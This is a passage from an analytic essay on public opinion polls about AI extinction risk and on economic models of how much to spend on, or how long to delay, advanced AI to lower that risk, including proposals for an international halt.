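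Some of the coverage left out these differences. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgement about risk as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described the same poll in even stronger terms, though a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

### Deadlines and percentages

Rethink Priorities asked the same respondents how likely extinction was in the next 10 years and in the next 50, so this comparison isolates the effect of the time frame better than most. The share who thought extinction at least moderately likely was 9% for the 10-year period and 22% for the 50-year period. For both periods, most people thought it only slightly likely or not at all likely.

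The share is higher still when the question sets no deadline, at 44% in YouGov's 2023 poll and 53% in Yahoo's 2025 poll. Someone who expects machines to replace humanity in a thousand years can answer "likely" but have little reason to give up anything now, so these figures are poor evidence of support for urgent action.

The missing deadline may not explain the whole gap between 22% and 44%, because the two pollsters also offered different answer options. In the Rethink Priorities poll, someone who thought the chance was small could answer "slightly likely", which did not count towards the 22%. In YouGov's poll, the closest option may have been "somewhat likely", which did count towards the 44%.

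In a Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, Elsey and Moss found that the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. That median is three times the one AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment. The 15% is not a reliable guide to the odds at which people would bet, because the experiment by Karger and colleagues showed that such estimates can fall sharply when the format of the question changes.

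### Prompted and unprompted answers

All of those questions suggest the idea of extinction by AI to the respondent. Elsey and Moss avoided this by asking British adults to type in three likely causes of human extinction. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (Rethink Priorities, 2024) | Chosen from a list (YouGov, 2023) |
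|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the first survey named three causes, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two on average. That alone should have made most of the shares in the first survey higher, as it probably did for climate change, pandemics and asteroids. AI's share was instead about half as large. (The share for nuclear weapons was also lower, but many people typed simply "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately.)

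Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem a respectable answer.

A little evidence supports the second explanation. In its 2023 American survey, Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many others thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while only 9% of respondents thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden an embarrassing belief but still attributed it to others, or respondents may just be bad at guessing what others think. Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

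The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such dangers, asked the same kind of open question in the United States and the Netherlands. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, close to the British figure.

These answers measure how readily AI comes to mind as a danger. Respondents could give only three answers, so some of the nine in ten who left out AI might still worry about it, having listed war, climate change and disease instead. Respondents who named AI don't necessarily think extinction is probable. The answers were also collected well before the warnings of September 2026.

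### The tendency to agree

Respondents often agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially when they have no settled opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. The Yahoo/YouGov poll is a good place to look for it, because it asked about several predictions that are hard to reconcile. According to Android Central, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. If everyone rated both statements, the overlap must be at least

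61% + 63% − 100% = 24%

So at least about a quarter of respondents thought both were likely. Someone who is quite unsure could call each "somewhat likely" without contradiction. But that answer would then express very little confidence, and some of the 53% who said AI would probably destroy humanity may have been just as unsure. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample whether AI will destroy humanity and the other half whether humanity will survive AI. If a majority of each half said yes, the habit of agreeing would be responsible.

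A pollster's description of AI can also affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University told respondents that AI meant "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% leaned towards expecting more good than harm. It suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also let people choose between more degrees of good and harm, which probably drew them away from the middle. In its poll, 19% expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's.

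The names attached to a proposal might also sway people. In spring 2023 YouGov asked about a pause on some AI research, and one version of the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Support ranged from 58 to 61% across the versions. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. Mentioning the disagreement probably made little difference, since one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support.

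Wording does not explain every gap between polls. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked very similar questions about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities found 70% and 21%. The surveys were about three months apart, and Rethink Priorities had recruited volunteers from an online pool and adjusted its results to match the population. Since nearly the same question produced a 15-point difference in support, smaller gaps between pollsters need not come from wording.

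### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

Agreeing with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement means accepting that AI poses some risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people for their reasons. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the 31.2% of the new sample who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

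| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for rejecting the statement, that other priorities matter more, doesn't require denying the danger. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others said that climate change would kill us first. Younger people gave this reason more often (43.3%) than older people (27.8%). A respondent who rejected the statement because of the comparison with nuclear war might still support a good deal of action on AI. Of the 31.2% who disagreed with the statement, only 23.4% wrote that AI would not cause extinction, which is about 7% of the whole sample. More people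 may have believed this without writing it, but outright denial was clearly much less common than disagreement with the statement.

Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people thought nobody needed to worry about AI yet because it was not dangerous yet. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another couldn't get Siri to transcribe text messages reliably. Both were describing the technology of 2023 or earlier. Better systems could change their minds, but would do less to persuade people who believe a machine can only do what someone programmed it to do.

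Some respondents gave reasons that experts also give. One asked why people couldn't just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, and about a third of the experts in Field's survey held a similar view. Only two respondents objected that AI has no body, which is close to Brooks's objection about robots.

Agreement can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. Many who agreed just repeated that AI was risky, and the 59% may include people who would rank AI below both pandemics and nuclear war.

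### Which changes over time are real

Some of the best-known poll results come from four different questions, so the apparent rise across them is not good evidence that Americans are growing more afraid. The results were 46% in April 2023, 53% in October 2025, and 63% and 73% in September 2026. When The Argument's 27% from early summer 2026 is included, fear appears to halve within about seven months and then more than double by September, which is very unlikely to have happened.

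Pollsters need to repeat the same question to tell whether opinion has changed, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024. The later poll sampled 1,110 people and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the fall is too large to be due to chance. The April 2023 poll came soon after technology leaders published their letter calling for a pause, which may have made concern unusually high. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

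Attitudes towards AI in general followed a similar course. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after improving for two years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. But answers to such broad questions also reflect worries about jobs and other issues, so they can't show whether fear of extinction has grown.

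The effect of the events of summer and autumn 2026 on opinion is harder to judge. Both before and after the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. People may have become more worried about extinction while their view of AI in daily life stayed the same. Repeating YouGov's question would test this better than another poll with new wording.

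### Party, age and sex

In recent polls, both Democrats and Republicans are worried, Democrats somewhat more so. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. Most of the gap was in the next answer, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The two groups disagreed more about what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause and 28% wanted development to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters.

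Democrats and Republicans differed more on the speed of AI development. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held this view. Most people in both parties still thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

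This division between the parties may be recent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. On the same question in August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, though overall confidence had barely changed.

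The format of a question can even reverse which party appears more concerned about AI. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. Something similar may have happened in Britain, where voters for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI and were much less likely to name climate change. Elsey and Moss advise caution about the result because they could not readily explain it.

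Younger people tend to consider extinction from AI more likely. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that the share who thought it at all likely fell with age. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were also more concerned about the pace of development than people over 60. But in 2023 the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause, although they were the most doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

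Women showed a similar pattern in the 2023 survey. They were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more of them wanted a pause. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose one. Women expected less good from AI, which may be why they saw less reason to hurry. In Britain, men seemed slightly more likely than women to name AI as a cause of extinction, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

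People who say they know a lot about AI are more worried than average. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and many who consider themselves well informed may have read more of the warnings.

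## How much it would be worth giving up to lower the risk

A person who thinks AI might kill everyone still has to decide how much is worth giving up to make that less likely. Governments make a similar decision on a smaller scale when they judge whether a safer road or car is worth the money, and economists have extended the governments' method to cover human extinction.

### The value of a statistical life

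Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay per expected death avoided when the risk to each of them is small. It is not the price of any particular person's life, since nobody knows in advance whose life the money will save.

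The economics newsletter Platypus Economics applies a value of $10 million per life to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives a year. Each life saved therefore costs $1.2 million, which is a bargain at that value.

According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, European agencies tend to estimate the figure from stated preferences, by asking people what they would pay, while American ones mostly use revealed preferences, by studying how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

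### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, applied the method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts with a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. Avoiding that risk would be worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the money would protect all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and people could spread the payment over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, paying 5 to 10% of their income a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

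Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. A friend of his who writes Platypus Economics disclosed this and added that both of Jones's papers on the subject came before the move.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. The best amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove, and if money can remove none of it, the best amount is zero. Jones assumes that the risk falls as spending rises:

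δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, which he sets at half. N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α measures how well the spending works. As spending grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the risk falls towards 0.5%. To choose α, Jones uses ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. He assumes that ξ is also half, so spending that much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

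Jones's August 2025 slides, which have the same title as the paper, include an approximate formula for s, the best share of GDP to spend each year:

s ≈ φ × δ₀ × v − 1/(ξT)

T is the number of years until the danger arrives, which Jones sets at 10. The value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is v. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year. Together these adjustments reduce v to about 120. The formula then gives

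0.5 × 1% × 120 = 60%

1/(0.5 × 10) = 20%

60% − 20% = 40%

The 60% is the value of removing all the removable risk. The 20% is a deduction for the limited effect of spending, and this deduction would be larger if spending were less effective or if there were less time to spend.

The approximation is accurate only for small shares. People who gave up 40% of their income would miss each further dollar more, and that dollar would remove less risk. In Jones's full model, the best share is 15.8%. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the approximation gives 30% − 20% = 10%, close to the exact answer of 8.3%.

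| Change to Jones's main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the range for the initial risk was widened to 0 to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best amount was zero in 13% of the runs.

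Spending nothing is best, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is the 60% from the earlier calculation. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6. An initial risk of 0.1% would make it 0.3. In each of these cases Jones would spend nothing.

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. In his main case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Spending a year's GDP would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

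The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The 60% is a one-time payment of 60% of one year's GDP, whereas s is the share people pay each year for ten years. Spread over the decade, the 60% becomes 6% a year. The product in the test for spending nothing then falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best share in the main case is zero.

Large spending can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. At that level, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $125,000 per person, which is more than it would cost.

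A smaller claim in the slides holds up better. Jones writes that it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. That is roughly $300 per American, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending pays for itself by lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 33,000. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones goes further and claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. To break even, each year's spending would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 12,000. We can apply either test without knowing the total risk, as long as we have some reason to think the spending would reduce it by that much.

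### Growth against survival

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), deals with the opposite choice, how much risk to accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, Platypus Economics explains, the survivors would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that nobody had survived:

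1.10⁴⁰ ≈ 45

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Whether this is a good bet depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Jones found that people with these preferences would accept the 33% risk. When γ is 2 or 3, the highest risk people would accept drops to 2% or less.

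The drop is so large because a higher γ limits how much well-being extra wealth can add. When γ is 2, the well-being from consuming c is −1/c plus a constant. If today's consumption is 1, doubling it raises −1/c from −1 to −0.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 0. One doubling therefore provides half of all the well-being that more wealth could ever add. Even becoming 45 times richer would add little compared with what people would lose by dying.

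People would accept more risk if AI also cured diseases. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do, so even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. In Jones's model, people care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same sensitivity. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide whether to build an AI that will take over all important decisions. If it shares human goals, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. With future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the highest risk the planner should accept is:

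| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a γ above 1 realistic for most people, but they worry that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI, just because one cares more about becoming very rich.

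They also estimate what society should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop the AI from being developed. With a γ of 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth about 70% of consumption or more, every year forever. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 87.5%:

1 − e^(−0.10 × 20.8) ≈ 87.5%

The 0.10 is the risk, and 20.8 is average well-being over the whole future, with later years given less weight. Nearly half of the 20.8 comes from the assumed growth.

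A payment of 87.5% would leave people with an eighth of their consumption at first. But at 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, by which point they would be back where they started and getting richer quickly. Most of the payment would come from wealth that doesn't exist yet. The calculation also assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, whereas Jones allows for spending that does little or nothing to reduce it. The 87.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone should spend now.

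### The lives that delay could cost

Many people who fear extinction want a halt or a long delay instead of more spending on safety. If AI could cure diseases, a delay would mean that more people die of those diseases before the cures arrive.

Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now emphasizes the lives that could be lost by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but about 170,000 people already die every day from causes unrelated to AI. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will soon die without it.

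In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. A friendly superintelligence might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

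The 97% figure depends on treating the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom doesn't think people value their lives this way. He points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. His later models give less weight to distant years and let safety research reduce the risk while people wait.

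In those models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longer when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If the risk is extreme and research barely helps, the best choice is never to build the system. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before fully deploying it. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early to teach researchers much.

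A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if it arrives today, and a year of research would lower this to 18%. Bostrom's models give people with 40 years left a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The chance that a person survives both the wait and the AI is

0.975 × 0.82 ≈ 79.95%

With no wait it is 80%, so the delay gains nothing.

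But 2.5% is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. With that rate the delay is clearly worthwhile:

0.9925 × 0.82 ≈ 81.4%

People alive today will die at higher rates as they age, so 2.5% may be a reasonable average death rate over several decades. But a decision about a short delay depends on the next few years, and over that period Bostrom's assumption makes waiting look about three times as harmful as it is.

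The harm from waiting also depends on whether superintelligence is the only way to save these lives. Bostrom grants that if people became confident that other advances would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might be best to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive by then. Such advances could come from ordinary medicine or from narrower AI. In his slides, Jones suggests focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as one possible way to reduce the extinction risk.

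People would also disagree about timing even if they agreed about the risk. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so Bostrom's argument gives them more reason to want superintelligence soon. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is 58 and does not want it soon. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

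Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, though he doesn't conclude that every pause is a mistake. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work into secret military programmes. Enforcing it might require oppressive government, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, so the list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than evidence against having one.

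### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who are already alive. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk. In the discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

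Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad for any reason beyond the suffering and early deaths it would involve. If those are the only reasons, there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing not to have children, even though humanity would die out. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called such a choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit later argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because only the second war would prevent all the lives that might have followed.

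If Parfit is right, the argument from delay is much weaker. Many people would die during a ten-year wait, but they are few compared with all the people who might ever live, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify waiting. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch an AI they would otherwise have held back, so the total risk might not fall.

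Giving future people even modest weight changes the results. Jones added only as many future people as there are people now, and valued each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. In his model, this tripled the value of survival and raised the best share of GDP to spend on lowering the risk from 15.8% to 29.5%.

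Shulman and Thornley think that giving full weight to future generations would justify too much, including enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to abandon any even slightly dangerous technology, and keep trained survivors in sealed underground colonies. Voters would not tolerate this for long, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing it on them.

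They argue instead that governments should spend much more for the sake of people alive today. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. By their estimate, it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The expected number of American lives saved is at least

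0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 (using their rounded figures)

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

This is a careful argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes, but it provides little evidence about AI. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their other assumptions, the $10 billion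 for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

### Uncertain probabilities and very large losses

Jones's $100,000 is only as reliable as the 1% risk used to calculate it. With the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, it would be $38,000, and with Hubinger's 10% it would be $1 million. In Karger and colleagues' experiment, changing the question format cut estimates nearly a millionfold, and a cut that large would reduce the $100,000 to about ten cents. Jones's simulations don't remove this dependence on the chosen risk, because he also had to choose the range of risks they drew from.

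The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to large risks because it comes from small ones, often around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger, and almost nobody could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The amount people would pay per unit of risk must therefore fall at some point, as the total approaches everything they own. Jones's model allows for some of this, because each dollar people give up hurts them more than the last. But a person facing a large risk of death also has less reason to save her money, which could push the amount up.

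Extinction also differs from the same number of separate deaths. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects her children to survive if the job kills her, so her wage doesn't measure what she would pay to keep them alive as well. Growiec and Prettner point out that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, and that evolution may have made people more averse to dangers that threaten everyone at once. The standard figure may therefore be too low for extinction, even without counting future generations.

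The calculation also only makes sense if everyone pays together. An airbag protects the person who buys it, but one person's $100,000 would hardly change the risk of extinction.

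## What people say they would accept to prevent it

Any collective sacrifice to lower the risk of extinction would be made mostly through laws and treaties. Proposals range from a pause on the most advanced AI to a halt that governments would enforce even at the risk of war. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they would accept slower progress, but much less often whether they would accept larger sacrifices.

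### What the proposals would cost

In their draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation used to train an AI, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models are already over the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train a new model on that scale.

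The limits on chips would affect few households. Anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger collections would have to be kept in monitored buildings. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, and governments would interview them to check that they had stopped.

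The research ban would partly spare everyone else from inspection. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, training that needs 243 chips today would need only one five years from now (3⁵ = 243), and governments might eventually have to monitor home computers.

Ordinary people would mainly lose the benefits of better AI. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success. Developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but any cure that only a more capable general model could find would have to wait. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also expect losses in the financial markets, which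 would affect anyone whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies.

Even some people who expect AI to kill them would feel this loss. In the forum post *mourning a life without ai*, the writer says AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. They still expect a much better life than they would have had without recent AI progress, because they see some chance of living for billions of years in a utopia.

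Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas made a different proposal in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a company could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning legal action forcing it to dissolve. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

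*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover systems that only match human performance, so the public would give up some of AI's benefits before anyone had built the far more capable machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on their web page *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", once it understands the technology much better. They are asking people to wait for the benefits, whereas the bill would have people give them up permanently unless a later Congress changed the law.

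The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but its pause would begin in the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up within about six months of such a pause. Americans would then have lost their lead and gained very little safety, so Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the halt together.

They would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that refused to stop. Governments could then try other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Yudkowsky went further in 2023 and called for governments to enforce a halt even at the risk of war. Soares told The Spectator that states should back a treaty with military force.

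Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much a halt would lower the chance of extinction. Suppose enforcement carried a 2% chance of a war that killed a billion people, or 20 million deaths on average. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 82 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only these deaths, enforcement would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a point. But a war might also end the cooperation that the halt depends on, in which case it would have killed people without making extinction less likely. Pollsters seem not to have asked the public about this trade-off.

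### Trading speed for safety

Pollsters have asked people how fast AI should be developed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey, and Axios' *Americans to business* reports one by Harris. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just after the warnings of September 2026. TIME gives results from the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more caution. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll by the research firm Public First.

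| Poll of Americans | Date | Cautious option | Other option | Cautious vs other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Not given | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Harris (Axios) | 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 77% to 23% |
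| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | September 2026 | Ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| AI Policy Institute (TIME) | June 2024 | Use the US lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Public First (Dupont and colleagues) | Published May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if this lets countries like China take the lead | Stay at the frontier by developing new systems rapidly | 35% to 43% |

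The largest majorities came from questions that made caution easy to choose. Harris asked people to choose between getting AI right and making mistakes. Gallup asked them to choose between keeping the rules and developing AI as quickly as possible, which few people want. Neither question said how long the delay would be, so someone who would wait six months gave the same answer as someone who would wait thirty years. Harris's two figures add up to 100%, so people with no opinion seem to have had to pick a side, whereas 11% were unsure in Gallup's survey.

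In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers supported slower development, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest group. Yet by Bostrom's argument, old people have the most reason to hurry. Baby boomers might have been less willing to wait if Harris had asked about treatments for cancer or dementia instead of "breakthroughs".

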